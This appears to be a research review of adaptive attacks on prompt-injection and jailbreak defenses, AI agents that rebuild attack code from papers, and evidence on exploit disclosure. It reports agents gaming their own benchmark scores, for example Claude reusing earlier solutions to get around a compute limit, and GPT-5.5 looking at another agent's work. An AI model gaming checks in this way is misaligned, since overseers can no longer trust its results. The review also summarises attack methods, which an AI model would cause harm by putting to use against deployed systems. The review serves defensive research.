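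| SEP, fixed attacks | 98.9% | 2.9% | 1.8% |
| SEP, adaptive search | 100.0% | 93.7% | 13.3% |
| SEP, reinforcement learning | 98.1% | 94.0% | 1.8% |

Meta SecAlign and SecPO look almost equally good against the fixed attacks. Under the adaptive search, however, Meta SecAlign lowered the attack success rate on AgentDojo by only 2.5 points, while SecPO lowered it by more than 70.

A recent, difficult set of stored attacks can still expose a weak defense without a search for new ones, at least until developers begin training on those attacks. Chen and colleagues also used DTaP-Bench, a 2026 collection of stronger stored attacks on AI agents. These succeeded 45.9% of the time against Meta SecAlign and 7.6% against SecPO.

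### Advice to defenders, and an objection

Carlini and colleagues tell defense designers to try as hard as they can to break their defense once the design is finished. They advise asking why existing attacks might fail against it, then changing the attacks accordingly. Tramèr and colleagues recommend starting with the simplest attack on the whole system and adding complications only when it fails, because it's easier to see why a simple attack failed.

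For language models, Nasr and colleagues also advise designers to try to break their defense by hand, since they know it best, and to release it in a form that other people can easily attack. They warn against treating their automated attacks as the new target, because a defense that survives them may still fail against other attacks. Testers should also read the successful outputs. In the test of StruQ, the attacker learned to raise its score by repeating a phrase many times, so testers could learn little about the defense from that score.

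Some developers already pay outsiders to attack their systems. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a test in which participants looked for a single jailbreak strategy that would work on eight harmful requests. A response counted as a success if it earned at least half the score of an answer from a model without safeguards.

Eykholt and colleagues argue that adaptive testing can demand too much, because researchers often give the attacker unrealistic access and then reject any defense that isn't perfect. Their main example is a published attack on a system for detecting improper access to hospital records. The attacker was a doctor or nurse who could inspect the detection model and, in the harder version, knew 30% of the week's access requests, or about 24,700. A typical doctor would see about 140. Eykholt and colleagues would rather protect the whole system, for example by detecting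 when someone is probing it.

This criticism applies best to attacks that need a model's internal parameters. The search that Nasr and colleagues used on AgentDojo needed only the system's responses and sometimes a filter's confidence score. A company might well notice hundreds of strange requests from one account, but an attacker could practice on a separate copy if the system is publicly available. Monitoring is useful in either case, but it doesn't make a test against old prompts more informative.

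### Defenses tested adaptively in 2026

More designers now attack their own defenses. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026), for example, trains a separate attacker for each version of each model it tests. Outside tests still find weaknesses. *PISmith* (Yin, Geng and colleagues, 2026) introduced the program tried in *RAISED*, ran it on 13 benchmarks and found that leading prompt injection defenses remained vulnerable.

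SecPO is one of the stronger results so far. Its lead author, Sizhe Chen, also led the work on StruQ and Meta SecAlign, and another author, Chawin Sitawarin, ran the search that broke Meta SecAlign. SecPO follows the training loop of Mądry and colleagues but uses the jailbreak program PAIR instead of PGD. For each training example, one language model proposes injections, the model in training responds, and a third model scores the result. The best injection from 240 attempts is used for training. The process took 18 hours on 16 high-end graphics processors for a small Llama model.

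Chen and colleagues also changed what the model learns from each example. Meta SecAlign's method discourages a model from moving too far from its original behavior, so that it stays useful. When the input contains an injection, however, the original behavior is often to obey it. SecPO uses a different reference:

π_target(answer | input with injection) = π_original(answer | same input without injection)

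Here π is the probability that a model gives a particular answer. The model still has to stay close to its original behavior, but the comparison is now with how it originally behaved on the clean input.

Each change lowered the Llama model's failure rate against the adaptive search on SEP, from 89.1% with Meta SecAlign's method to 29.2% after Chen and colleagues added freshly optimized attacks, and to 12.3% with the new reference as well. PAIR differs from the attacks used in testing, so the model wasn't simply recognizing attacks it had trained on.

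The Qwen results suggest that stored attacks can still be useful for training if they are strong enough. To save computing time, Chen and colleagues trained that larger model on injections they had already optimized against Llama. With Meta SecAlign's original method, this training lowered the success rate of the adaptive search from 93.7% to 60.9%, and that of reinforcement learning from 94.0% to 6.5%. Adding the new reference lowered the adaptive search's success rate further, to 13.3%. Stored attacks may still be worse than fresh ones, but the experiment can't settle that because the two models differ. Chen and colleagues have released the injections, so other developers can train on them without running the search themselves.

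SecPO assumes that the agent knows which text to distrust, and its main tests didn't include attacks that use the model's gradients. The search found attacks that worked against it in seven of 80 AgentDojo cases, mostly by presenting an unauthorized action as a necessary part of the user's task. In about half of the successful DTaP-Bench attacks, the agent also finished the user's task, so the user might not notice anything wrong. Chen and colleagues ran these tests themselves and say they don't consider prompt injection solved.

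RETA, a defense by He and colleagues, trains an agent to check whether its next action follows from the user's request, instead of looking for text that resembles an attack. They tested it on two models with six adaptive attacks, each of which succeeded in fewer than 10% of cases. The average success rates for the two models were 2.92% and 3.75%, or seven and nine successes out of 240 cases (40 per attack). The result is encouraging, but a few more successes would raise these rates noticeably.

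OpenAI has applied the same idea on a much larger scale. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) say in *GPT-Red* that models quickly overfit to collections of stored attacks because the collections are small. They trained an attacking model alongside several defending models. The attacker earns a reward for a valid attack that works, and a defender earns one for resisting the attack and completing its original task. As the defenders improve, the attacker has to find new attacks. The training used about as much computing power as some of OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning runs.

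The finished attacker found working attacks on every model in the GPT-5 series up to GPT-5.5, and OpenAI used it to train GPT-5.6. Wallace and colleagues report that GPT-5.6 is highly robust across their tests but say robustness in general is "far from solved". According to Chen and colleagues, the large companies keep their full training methods private, so outsiders can't repeat this work. Some of the expertise came from published research, though, as Milad Nasr and Kai Xiao helped write both *The Attacker Moves Second* and *GPT-Red*.

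Defenses that restrict what an agent can do, whatever the model decides, have been tested less against adaptive attacks. One such system, CaMeL, plans the agent's actions before it reads any untrusted text. Nasr and colleagues left out such defenses because their attacks could not have changed the plan in most scenarios, although they note that these defenses suit only some tasks. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) says that CaMeL's designers and a few others have attacked their own systems, but that most security figures for this group still come from fixed benchmarks. Researchers have not yet agreed on a standard adaptive test for these defenses.

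## AI agents that rebuild and extend attack code

Testing a defense properly usually means redesigning an attack to fit it, which takes skilled people a lot of time. AI agents (language models that can run programs and act on the results) now do some of this work. They can also turn a published description of an attack into working code, so keeping attack code private may be less effective than it once was.

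### An early test on image defenses

AutoAdvExBench measured whether agents could break published defenses for image classifiers on their own. Carlini and colleagues first had to find defenses that still ran. They searched 612,495 papers and found 1,652 that might propose defenses. From these, they chose by hand 211 that definitely did, had public code and differed enough from one another. They could get only 46 to work. Most of the others still failed after a few hours, usually because they needed outdated software or lacked instructions. Some papers proposed several defenses or had more than one implementation, so the 46 provided 51 targets.

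The agent had to alter 1,000 pictures so that the defended model mislabeled them, keeping each change within the usual size limit. It succeeded if the model's accuracy fell below half its original level. For comparison, Carlini and colleagues added 24 exercises from a Google course, which implement real defenses as simply as possible. They added the last two rows of the table in the version published in July 2025.

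| Attacker | Teaching exercises broken | Research defenses broken |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75% | 13% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 54% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
| Best combination of agents | 87% | 37% |

Messy code caused much of the difficulty. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 31 of the 51 research defenses into a form it could run, obtained usable gradients for 22 and broke 11. No model in the original test broke any of the 16 defenses written for an old version of TensorFlow, because the agents kept calling functions that didn't exist in it. Giving an agent a paper describing a successful attack on the defense didn't help much. Attacks cost $0.51 to $3.74 per defense, depending on the model. There seem to be no public scores for models newer than Opus 4, so the benchmark is a poor guide to what agents can do now.

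### Starting with 33 attacks or with one

*Claudini* gives agents the task of improving on the GCG family of attacks. An agent reads the code of earlier attacks and their scores, writes a new version, runs it on a fixed computing budget and uses the result to plan the next version. It repeats this without help, although a person can step in if it gets stuck or starts to cheat.

To test how much the agents relied on earlier work, the researchers ran Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 under two conditions. In one, the agent had the code and results of all 33 published methods and started from the strongest. In the other, it had only GCG. The task was again to make a model, this time Qwen2.5-7B, output random sequences of tokens. A lower loss means a better result.

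| Agent | Best loss with GCG only | Best loss with all 33 methods |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.12 | 0.12 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.03 | 1.06 |

The strongest published method scored 3.78 with its default settings. Both agents easily beat that score when they had the library. Opus 4.6 also beat it starting from GCG alone, so withholding the library would have slowed that agent but not stopped it from beating the published method.

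The agents that started with only GCG still had internet access, although nobody told them to look for other attacks. Opus 4.6 found one online and downloaded a small model to use with it, while GPT-5.5 mostly kept adjusting GCG's settings. At one point GPT-5.5 noticed that a Claude agent was using the same processors, looked at the Claude agent's solutions and tried to build on them. The researchers stopped the run and resumed it from an earlier point. An agent with no access to other people's work might have done worse, so the experiment may understate how much the agents depend on that work.

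Agents with the library also knew how well each attack had performed and had a better starting point. Some of their advantage may have come from that information rather than the code. The paper reports only one result per agent in each condition, so it doesn't show how much results vary between runs. The scores also come from the sequences the agents practiced on. With the library, GPT-5.5's best version scored 1.06 on those but 2.10 on new ones. Still, the gap between the two conditions is large for both agents, so the library probably helped.

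### Mostly recombination

The researchers traced how 124 versions from one Claude run derived from one another. Most versions only changed the settings of an earlier one, and one design had 46 such variants. The larger improvements usually came from merging parts of published attacks. Opus 4.6 and another model, Kimi K2.6, independently settled on the same pairing of two attacks from 2024.

One of that pair, ADC, had an average loss of 4.47 when used alone, slightly worse than plain GCG's 4.43, so someone who kept only the highest-ranked attacks might have left it out. Attacks in a public library can therefore help an agent even if they aren't impressive on their own.

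New ideas were rare, and most were ways to get a stuck search moving again. The researchers suspect their setup was partly responsible, because agents had to run a complete attack each time and couldn't easily test part of an idea. They regard the results as a lower limit on what such agents can do.

Recombination was enough to beat the published attacks on realistic tasks. The best existing method got 47.5% of 40 new harmful requests past GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, a model that screens messages. Attacks from two separate Claude runs got 75% and 80% past it. Against Meta-SecAlign-70B, the best agent-designed attacks succeeded in 100% of 50 test cases, compared with 82% for the best of the tuned older methods. The agents had developed those attacks on three unrelated models.

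One of the two best Claude versions still did worse than plain GCG on Llama-2-7B, with an average loss of 4.49 compared with 4.15, even though Llama 2 was one of the models used to develop that version. All of these attacks need access to a model's internal parameters, so an outsider can't run them directly on a closed commercial model.

The agents sometimes improved their scores without improving the attack. After about 95 versions in one run, Claude began searching for lucky starting points and reusing earlier solutions to get around the computing limit. Its practice score improved greatly, but its results on new cases did not. GPT-5.5 took eight attempts to find a shortcut that gave a nearly perfect score on random sequences, but the resulting attack did worse against Meta-SecAlign than the tuned older methods. Researchers who use these agents still need to check the results on new cases.

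Other researchers have applied the same approach to jailbreaks. In *AutoRISE* (2026), a coding agent repeatedly rewrites a jailbreak program and keeps a change only if the program's score improves.

### Rebuilding attacks from papers

Agents can also rebuild an attack whose code isn't available. In Jailbreak Foundry, the system by Fang and colleagues, one agent turns a paper into a detailed plan, another writes the program and a third checks it against the plan line by line. If the checker finds a mistake, the program goes back for revision, up to a fixed number of times.

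The system rebuilt 30 published jailbreaks, eight of them from the paper alone. It took 28.2 minutes per attack on average, and 82% of runs finished within an hour. The rebuilt attacks' success rates averaged only 0.26 percentage points above the published ones because errors in opposite directions cancel out. Individual rates ranged from 16 points below the published rate to 20 points above it, and differed from it by 5.7 points on average.

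On average, 82.5% of the code behind each attack was shared, so someone with the library has little left to write when a new attack appears. The shared code includes a common core of 2,014 lines, which handles jobs such as sending requests and keeping logs and is counted as part of every attack. Attacks can therefore share most of their code even when their ideas differ.

The eight attacks rebuilt from papers alone had an average success rate of 85.6%, compared with 90.0% in the original papers. The 22 attacks rebuilt with the help of official code averaged about two percentage points above their published results. The two groups contain different attacks, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of having the code.

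Fang and colleagues tested that effect by rebuilding five attacks with and without their official code. The average success rate was 86.3% with the code and 66.5% without it, while the original papers reported 77.0%. Two attacks lost only about five points without the code, but GTA, a more complicated attack, lost almost 49. The researchers chose the five partly because some had greatly exceeded their published results, so the average loss for other attacks may be smaller.

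### What withholding code still achieves

Withholding the code for a published method now gives much less protection against people who couldn't write it themselves, because an agent can often write it for them in half an hour.

Withholding code can still weaken a complicated attack, at least for a while. Fang and colleagues found that official code mainly supplied small details missing from the papers, such as default settings. Authors who want to make rebuilding difficult would therefore also have to leave important details out of the paper, which would make their results harder for other researchers to check.

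A poor rebuild may also mislead defenders more than it hinders attackers. Suppose an attack would succeed 90% of the time, but a version rebuilt without the original code succeeds only 45% of the time. An attacker who sees it fail can keep improving it or switch to another attack. A developer testing a new defense may take the same result as evidence that the defense works and stop testing.

Judging by *Claudini*, withholding a whole library would probably slow agents more than withholding one program. But an attacker could tell an agent to find the papers and rebuild the library first. At Jailbreak Foundry's average speed, rebuilding 33 attacks would take about 16 hours. This estimate is rough because most of the 33 methods use gradients, and Fang and colleagues did not test such attacks. They also acknowledge that their system, whose code is public, could make known jailbreaks easier to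 misuse.

### Cheaper attacks and cheaper tests

The agents in *Claudini* ran on subscriptions costing between $20 and $200, and each run used five data-center graphics processors. Many people could afford to rent that hardware for a short time, and they wouldn't need to know the research literature. *Claudini* describes the potential for serious misuse as limited because the attacks need access to a model's internal parameters. That requirement gives some protection to closed models but none to open ones, and the jailbreaks in *Jailbreak Foundry* don't need such access.

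Defenders can start running the same agents on their own models before release, and they always have those models' internal parameters. *Claudini* argues that no claim of robustness is credible unless the defense survives attacks designed by such an agent. This test would be a much better minimum than the stored attacks that many papers still use.

Wallace and colleagues report that OpenAI has used progressively stronger attacking models in training every production model since GPT-5.2. They also tested GPT-5.5, which had no special training as an attacker, on scenarios from a 2025 prompt injection competition. Its single attempts succeeded about as often as human participants' attacks, and it did better when it could try attacks on the target first. A small company could therefore get useful tests from a general-purpose model, but an attacker could use the same model.

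Automated attacks aren't always a hard test of a defense. *APEX* (2026), which proposes a defense for AI agents, describes an attempt to test it with AutoDojo, an automated attack tool. AutoDojo did little better than the benchmark's original attacks, so the researchers left it out of their main results. They note that the finding applies only to the attack and model they tried. Before relying on such a tool, testers can check that it reliably breaks an undefended system.

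### Agents that repair defenses

AI agents are well suited to finding attacks because a program can usually check whether an attack worked, so an agent can try hundreds of versions and keep the best. Defenses are harder to score because they have to keep the system useful and withstand attacks that nobody has tried yet. Even so, some researchers have begun to automate repairs.

Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Hacks Agents*, had AI agents look for weaknesses in coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex. For each weakness, their system records the condition that makes it possible. For example, a coding agent might make a restricted change because it doesn't check a claim of ownership, and a patch can add the missing check. On one of the paper's three benchmarks, patches based on these conditions lowered the attack success rate by 41 percentage points, 14 points more than the best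 general-purpose defense did.

Ruan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Handcrafted Security*, automated more of the process. Their system, HARD, maintains a written security policy for an AI agent and a rule that can block the agent's actions. It improves them in repeated rounds:

1. The agent faces a set of attacks, and the system collects the cases in which it did something harmful or failed to do useful work.
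2. A language model decides whether the policy or the blocking rule needs to change in each case.
3. Another language model edits that part, changing as little as possible.

Ruan and colleagues then tested the result on attacks the system hadn't used for these repairs. When a user gave the agent a malicious task directly, the attack success rate was about 66% with no defense and at least 36% with the best of three handcrafted defenses. HARD lowered the rate to 12–15% (the paper's text and table give slightly different figures).

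HARD's advantage was much smaller against an attacker that revised its prompts after seeing how the agent responded. That attacker succeeded 26.5% of the time against HARD and 30.1% against the best handcrafted defense. The percentages are consistent with a test of 83 cases, which would make the gap only three cases. The attack may also have been fairly weak, since it succeeded only 36.1% of the time against an undefended agent. HARD did better against attacks that spread a harmful goal over several harmless-looking requests. These succeeded 12.1% of the time against HARD and 24.1% against the best handcrafted defense.

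The results also depended on which model wrote the repairs. In a test where attackers had planted false information in the agent's memory, the unrepaired agent completed 57.8% of its users' tasks while under attack, and the attacks succeeded 63.9% of the time. Repairs by Claude Opus 4.6 cut the attack success rate to 7.7% and raised task completion to 85.3%. Repairs by GPT-5.5 cut the attack success rate to 20.3%, but they were so restrictive that task completion fell to 7.2%.

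## What exploit release shows in software security

Very little data exists on the harm that published machine learning attacks do, but software security has a longer record. Researchers there often publish proof-of-concept exploits, programs showing that an attacker could use a particular software flaw. Security companies count the attacks that follow and measure how quickly organizations repair their systems.

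### The Cyentia and Kenna study

Kenna Security's *Prioritization to Prediction, Volume 7* (2021) compares flaws whose exploit code appeared before the vendor's patch with those whose code appeared after it. Kenna, which sold software for managing security flaws, commissioned the study and supplied data from nearly 500 organizations with 13 million computers and other assets. The Cyentia Institute, a research firm, analyzed almost 60,000 flaws that became public from 2017 to 2020. Fortinet, a maker of security equipment, contributed records of attacks its products had detected.

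Of all the flaws, 6.5% had public exploit code, 3.7% had recorded attacks, and 1.3% had both. So about four in five flaws with public exploit code had no recorded attacks, and about two in three exploited flaws had no public code.

When exploit code came out before the patch, attacks came an average of 98 days earlier, measured from the patch's release. This figure compares all attack activity over two years, not just the first attacks, although Cyentia Institute's summary of *Prioritization to Prediction, Vol. 7* describes it as attacks starting 98 days earlier. An earlier study by the same partners, Cyentia and Kenna Security, found a shift of 47 days. Kenna advises readers not to make much of the difference between the two figures, because the shift grows the longer analysts follow the flaws.

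Early release might still help defenders if it led them to repair their systems sooner, but Cyentia's analysts found no sign of this. The mean time to repair was 63 days when the code came first and 53 days when the patch came first. Organizations needed 112 days in the first case and 97 in the second to repair half of the affected systems. (The means are approximations, because many flaws were still unrepaired when the study ended.)

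The analysts also compared exploited flaws that had public code with those that had none, regardless of when the code was released. Flaws with code had nearly 15 times as much attack activity, spread over six times as many organizations. Among flaws that let an attacker run programs on someone else's computer, those with code had nearly 30 times as much activity. The analysts concluded that releasing exploits before patches, and perhaps releasing them at all, helps attackers more than defenders.

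### Other explanations for the figures

Kenna Security's analysts tested two hypotheses for the 98-day shift: that early code speeds up repairs, and that it only makes existing attacks visible sooner. They didn't test whether the flaws differed from the start, yet their report lists among its key findings that they "ruled out all other hypotheses."

That difference could be large, because attackers and exploit writers both favor widely used software. Suppose attackers use each of ten flaws in popular software 150 times and each of ten flaws in obscure software five times, whether or not anyone has published code. Researchers publish exploits for nine of the popular flaws and one of the obscure ones. Flaws with published code then average 135.5 attacks and the rest average 19.5, a ratio of about seven, even though publication had no effect. Attacks could also lead to publication, if researchers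 notice an attack in progress and then publish code to explain it.

Some of the 98 days may also reflect slow vendors rather than fast attackers, because the delay before attacks is counted from the patch. Suppose two flaws both become known on day 0, with exploit code appearing on day 30 and attacks beginning on day 100. If the first flaw is patched on day 10, it counts as "patch first", with attacks 90 days after the patch. If the second is patched on day 60, it counts as "exploit first", with attacks 40 days after the patch. Attackers behaved identically, but the second flaw's attacks appear to come 50 days sooner because its patch was later.

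The repair times have a similar problem. They are counted from the date a flaw became public, so they include any wait for a patch. Kenna's chief technology officer, Ed Bellis, told Infosecurity Magazine that in the earlier study, of 473 exploited flaws, security teams were slower even after the patch came out. Neither study suggests that early exploit code speeds up repairs.

The idea that early code only reveals attacks already under way came from the Cyentia Institute itself, in an analyst's post about the earlier study. The analyst pointed out that security companies use exploit code to write signatures, the patterns their equipment uses to recognize attacks, and that an attack without a signature may go unnoticed. The analyst, who had once coined an insulting name for people who publish exploits carelessly, admitted to a long-standing bias against them and said the evidence might change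 that view.

The 2021 study tested this idea in two ways. The first was to look for a burst of detections when a signature came into use. On the signature's first day, 17% of exploited flaws had a detection, but less than 0.2% of all detected attacks happened on that day. The second figure is weak evidence, because earlier, undetected attacks don't add to the first day's count. If attacks continued at a steady rate for two years, only about 0.14% would fall on any one day.

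Their other test is more convincing. Signatures tended to arrive later when the exploit came before the patch, possibly because early release disrupts cooperation between researchers, vendors and security companies. If signatures did arrive later in these cases, faster signatures can't explain the earlier attacks.

Kenna also had a commercial interest in the result. Its product helped customers decide which flaws to repair first, and Kenna advised them in the report to track new exploit code when setting those priorities. This doesn't make the figures wrong, and the slower repairs don't support the usual argument for early release. But the factor of 15 is better evidence that exploit code predicts attacks than that it causes 15 times as many.

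### Disclosure and pressure on vendors

To repair a flaw, the vendor has to write a patch and users have to install it. The Kenna figures are about users installing patches, but the report uses them as evidence against the claim that early code makes vendors release patches sooner.

*An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patching Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2006) estimated that disclosing a flaw made vendors 137% more likely to patch it and that immediate disclosure brought the patch forward by almost 29 days. The estimates used records from SecurityFocus, a security website, and CERT/CC, a center that passes reports of flaws to vendors. A later version appeared in a journal in 2010 as *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*.

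Shape of Code (2016), a blog about software engineering data, used the same data to plot how long publicly and privately disclosed flaws went unpatched, and questioned the popular belief that publicity speeds up patches. But a simple plot doesn't adjust for other differences between the two groups. For example, Arora and colleagues found that vendors patch severe flaws faster, so the plot could mislead if more of the privately disclosed flaws were severe.

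The records are also from 2001 to 2003, when vendors may have needed more pressure than they do now. Publicity can't do much to hurry a vendor that has already finished the patch, and in the 2019 data that Infosecurity Magazine reported on, about 60% of flaws had a patch before their official publication. Over 80% had one within a few days of publication.

Arora and colleagues also found that vendors responded more slowly to flaws that CERT/CC didn't handle. They suggest that CERT/CC's close contacts with vendors and its analysis of the flaws may have helped. If so, part of the benefit comes from a good intermediary and doesn't require anyone to publish an exploit.

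### A defender's case for publishing exploits

Some defenders want exploits published even when a patch is available. *Disclosing Proof-of-Concept (PoC) Exploits for Vulnerabilities*, an essay by a security specialist who builds protections into software, accepts that vendors should first get notice and a reasonable time to prepare a patch, usually 90 days. After that, it favors releasing a complete working exploit in most cases.

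Developers can run a working exploit to test whether a system still has the flaw, and run it again after later updates to check that the flaw hasn't returned. Many people who build defenses can't write exploits themselves, even from a detailed description. A failed exploit doesn't prove the flaw is gone, however, because it may have failed for an unrelated reason. Static attacks on machine learning models have the same limitation.

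The other reason is education. Defenders who study many exploits may notice a technique that several exploits share and find a way to block it everywhere. They may also learn which part of a system is fragile enough to need isolating from the rest. The essay considers education more important in the long run than helping organizations decide what to repair first.

Kenna's data can't measure such benefits. If ten published exploits lead a developer to add a protection that stops the next hundred, attack counts will show the harm within months but can't show the attacks prevented years later.

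The two sides disagree less about timing. A working exploit is almost as useful for testing and teaching if researchers publish it some weeks after the patch. Kenna Security recommends such a delay and praises Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws, for giving users an extra 30 days to install patches before it publishes full details.

### Exploits written by AI

All of these data come from a time when few people had the skills to write an exploit. AI agents can now do much of this work, as they can with attacks on machine learning models. An attacker with such an agent may need only the patch to write an exploit, because comparing the old and new code shows what the vendor repaired.

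In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) tested this on Firefox, a web browser with about 200 million users. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, publishes some security fixes in the browser's source code before users receive them in an update. GLM 5.3, a Chinese model that anyone can download, turned such fixes into working attacks on six recent versions of Firefox. The attack could read files and steal saved passwords from anyone who opened a malicious web page. The computing cost about $1,000.

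Criminals have started to do the same. In November 2026, Google reported finding a tool that turns patches into exploits (Laurente-Ticong, 2026, *Google Finds AI Tool Turning Security Patches Into Exploits*). Google found it running on an attacker's server (Faisal, 2026, *Google Says AI Agents Now Turn Patches Into Working Exploits*). The tool monitored popular web applications for security updates, identified what each one fixed, wrote an exploit and launched it without human help.

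*The Exploit Was the Bottleneck* (Ezra and Zhang, 2026), a post for the investment firm a16z, describes a campaign against print-management servers that the security company GreyNoise traced to one person running a few hundred AI agents. The agents wrote exploits for two flaws that had become public four days earlier, and they broke into the first victim in under four hours. The campaign reached 395 organizations, half of them schools, in 48 countries.

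Agents can sometimes find a flaw from even less information than a patch provides. Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, quotes a developer whose agents found an unpatched flaw after the developer told them roughly what it concerned. A leaked hint may now be as useful to an attacker as leaked code, which makes leaks a greater risk for open-source projects, where maintainers usually keep a flaw secret among themselves until the patch is ready.

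Industry figures also show faster exploitation, though they are weaker evidence about AI. Google's average time from a patch's release to the first attack was 63 days in 2018, −1 day in 2024 and about −7 days in 2025, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. A negative number means that attacks came before the patch. But a few early attacks can make the average negative even when most attacks come after the patch. For example, the average is −7 days if attackers use one flaw 40 days before its patch and three others four days after theirs. Also, someone who attacks before a patch exists can't have learned of the flaw from the patch.

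Most successful intrusions in 2025 still came from basic human and organizational failures, according to *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026). Mandiant, Google's incident response business, does not blame AI for that year's breaches.

Rapid7's *Threat Landscape Report Infographic* counts 146 newly disclosed severe flaws that attackers exploited in 2025, up from 71 in 2024. The median time for a flaw to join the US government's list of exploited flaws fell from 8.5 days to 5. Rapid7 sells security products, and the shorter time may only mean that officials became quicker to add flaws to the list.

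AI also helps people find flaws in order to repair them. In July 2026 the security firm VulnCheck reported that attackers had exploited only about 1% of the flaws discovered with AI (Poireault, 2026, *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild*). A VulnCheck researcher said AI had so far helped research more than exploitation. But many of those flaws were probably recent, so attackers had had little time to use them. The Google and GreyNoise cases also came later, and they concern how attackers exploit flaws, regardless of who found them.

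If agents can write an exploit from a patch, a published exploit saves attackers less time than it did in Kenna's data. It also saves defenders less time, because they can ask an agent to write a test. How quickly users install patches then matters more. In Kenna's study, organizations repaired half of the flaws in Google and Microsoft products in about 22 days, but took roughly 900 days to repair half of those in Linux and SAP software. Kenna Security attributes the faster repairs largely to coordinated disclosure and automatic updates.

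### Shevlane and Dafoe's framework

Shevlane and Dafoe's framework helps show which of these lessons apply to machine learning. It compares how much a publication helps attackers with how much it helps defenders.

The effect of publication depends partly on whether attackers would otherwise discover the knowledge themselves or get it from other attackers. If they would, publication changes little. Researchers sometimes add that another team would soon publish the same result. Shevlane and Dafoe think authors should disregard this and ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. This advice fits the many variants of GCG well because they matter more together than individually.

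Attackers must also be able to use what they learn. Some published exploits require almost no skill, while a scientific paper may be useless without expensive equipment or years of training. Shevlane and Dafoe also consider how easily knowledge of an attack can be turned into a defense. The design of a uranium centrifuge, for instance, doesn't help anyone build a better bomb shelter. Attacks on machine learning models are easier to use for defense, since Mądry and colleagues turned the PGD attack directly into a training method.

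How the release of an exploit affects defenders depends largely on whether a fix exists. The weakness may be superficial, like a mistake in one line of code, or part of how the system works. If nobody can remove it, defenders may still be able to detect attacks and respond. Publication can also bring more people to work on the problem, but it has little value as a warning if everyone already knows about the danger.

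A fix also has to reach the systems that need it. The owner of a website can repair it for every visitor at once, but other fixes have to be made in one place at a time. For example, when a researcher showed in 2003 how to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key, the only complete remedy was for each building to give up master keys.

### Four targets compared

The table applies Shevlane and Dafoe's questions to attack code for four particular targets.

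| Question | Software bug | Image classifier | Hosted language model | Downloadable language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Would attackers know anyway? | Often, from the patch or their own search | Yes, for standard attacks | Often, because prompts circulate online | Often, for the same reason |
| Can they use the code? | Yes, if it is a working exploit | Mainly if they have the model or a good substitute | Prompts yes, gradient-based attacks only indirectly | Yes, directly |
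| Does a fix exist? | Usually a complete one | Only a partial one | Only a partial one | Only a partial one |
| Does the fix spread? | In weeks or years, depending on the product | When the owner replaces the model | At once, to every user | Only to people who install a new version |

The biggest difference, shown in the third row, is that image classifiers have no equivalent of a software patch. A good patch removes a bug, so the published exploit stops working on every patched system. Even adversarial training stops only some attacks on a classifier. Attack code for classifiers therefore helps defenders mostly through research and testing, over years.

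Users of a hosted language model can't keep running an old version, which gives its operator an advantage over most software vendors. After someone publishes a jailbreak, the operator can block it for everyone the same day and suspend accounts that use it. A reworded prompt may still get through, but the operator can act quickly if it knows exactly what to block, which is a reasonable case for telling it before publishing.

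Whether people will install a safer version of a downloadable model depends partly on who the victim of the attack is. Someone who jailbreaks a model on their own computer has no reason to install one, and the developer can't withdraw copies that people already have. They can also retrain the model to stop refusing, so a published jailbreak may not add much to what they can already do. In a prompt injection, the person running the model is the victim and so has a strong reason to update it. This is closer to an ordinary software bug, except that the new version will probably be only somewhat more resistant to the attack.

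Shevlane and Dafoe's pessimism about AI research comes largely from cases such as voice cloning. Attack code for machine learning models targets digital systems, which they consider easier to repair than social ones, so their pessimism applies less strongly to it. But a model's weaknesses are spread through millions or billions of learned values, so developers can't fix them the way they would fix a line of code.

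### What real attackers use

Attackers mostly seem to ignore published machine learning attacks on classifiers, which makes the comparison with software exploits matter less for those systems. For *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2022), Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database, which then held more than 1,600 reports of AI failures. They found two results for "evasion" and six for "adversarial machine learning". In a 2023 talk about the work, Apruzzese and colleagues said they had found no evidence in the database of a real incident involving adversarial examples.

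They then examined a commercial system that uses image classifiers to recognize phishing pages, which imitate a company's website to steal passwords. In July 2022 the system was unsure about 9,174 pages that imitated the 40 most common targets. Two of the researchers looked through about 4,600 of them until they found 100 that might be adversarial examples.

The attackers used simple tricks that don't require a gradient, often several on one page. They changed the style of the company's name on 25 pages, blurred the logo on 23 and cropped images on 20. They left out the company's name on 16 pages and the logo on 13. Criminals have used such tricks for decades to stop software from reading the text in an image.

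Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge that they can't be certain how the attackers made these pages. They also looked only at pages that the detector classified with low confidence. Gradient-based attacks can make a model give a wrong answer with high confidence, as when an image classifier labeled a cat as guacamole. A phishing page that had this effect would have passed as harmless, and nobody would have reviewed it.

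Access is another obstacle for attackers. The same paper describes Facebook's four layers of spam protection, which look for automated activity, fake or stolen accounts, unusual behavior and finally forbidden content. The last layer contains most of the image and text classifiers that researchers like to attack. A spammer has to get past the other three first and usually can't tell which layer blocked a post. The first layer would probably detect an attack program that needs thousands of attempts.

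Some models are much easier to reach. Apruzzese and colleagues cite a 2021 study of mobile apps in which 41% of the apps that used machine learning didn't protect their models at all. An attacker could copy such a model and run a published attack on it.

The paper also analyzes a 2021 contest in which participants altered ten phishing pages to get past seven detectors. Four teams succeeded completely. The winners sent the detectors 320 queries, while the fourth-placed team sent 9,982, probably with an automated program. But the winners were two specialists who relied on detailed knowledge of web pages and finished on the last of the contest's 42 days. The third-placed team, one person, needed 608 queries and finished in 12 days. Researchers often judge attacks by the number of queries, which would make the winning method seem to take the least effort, although it took the most human time.

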